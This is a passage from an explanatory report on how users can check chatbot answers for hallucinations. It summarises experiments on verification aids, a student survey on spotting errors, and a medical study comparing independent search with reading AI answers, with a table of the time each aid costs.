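The researchers then built a tool that picks out questionable passages, ranks them by how much they need attention, explains the concern and suggests a response. They tested it with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking. Compared with a version that only displayed confidence cues, the tool made checking more efficient, directed more of people's effort to where it was needed and felt like less work. This suggests that a confidence score alone leaves much of the work to the user. The sample was small, though, and because both versions marked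 uncertainty in some way, the experiment doesn't show how much better the tool is than an ordinary chatbot.

### What users can do alone, and how long it takes

Developers have to build some of these aids, but users can apply others themselves. The times in the table cover the whole task of reading, checking and answering.

| Aid | Who has to act | Time per question or claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source passages | User | 2.5 minutes, compared with 1.0 for an explanation |
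| Opening an answer's links | User, if the developer supplies links | 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 if left closed |
| Searching the web without an AI answer | User | 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.1 with an AI answer |
| Adding a first-person hedge | Developer | 2.2 minutes, compared with 2.0 without one (may be chance) |
| Guidance without a stated answer | Developer, or user by asking for hints | Longer than with ordinary advice |
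| Ranking doubtful passages | Developer | More efficient than confidence cues alone |

Users can also ask for the best arguments for and against an answer, as in the fact-checking experiment, and look for contradictions. Asking a chatbot to hedge isn't enough to make its hedges reliable.

Students already use several of these methods. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Just over half of the 96 usable comments described judging the answer by how it read, for instance whether it seemed illogical or too general. The rest described checking the answer. About 70% of these checks used something outside the chatbot, such as lecture notes or running the code it had written, and 30% used the same model again, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Shoufan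 and Esmaeil recommend explicitly teaching students how to verify answers, but their survey did not measure how well any method worked or whether teaching it would help.

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who searched for themselves without AI answers got 74% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw AI answers without hedges, and they also finished sooner. But the AI was wrong half the time, which is much worse than most chatbots on most questions. If people's success rates stayed the same on the questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong, people with AI answers would do better overall once fewer than about 25% of the answers were wrong. Even then, people searching for themselves would do far better on the questions the AI got wrong, with 65% right instead of 33%.

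People with an AI answer were free to do the same search, but they reported searching the web themselves for only about 19% of the questions, compared with 93% for people without an AI answer. Users who want an independent check could search before they read the chatbot's answer. The experiment did not test this order, but it would at least ensure that they do the search.
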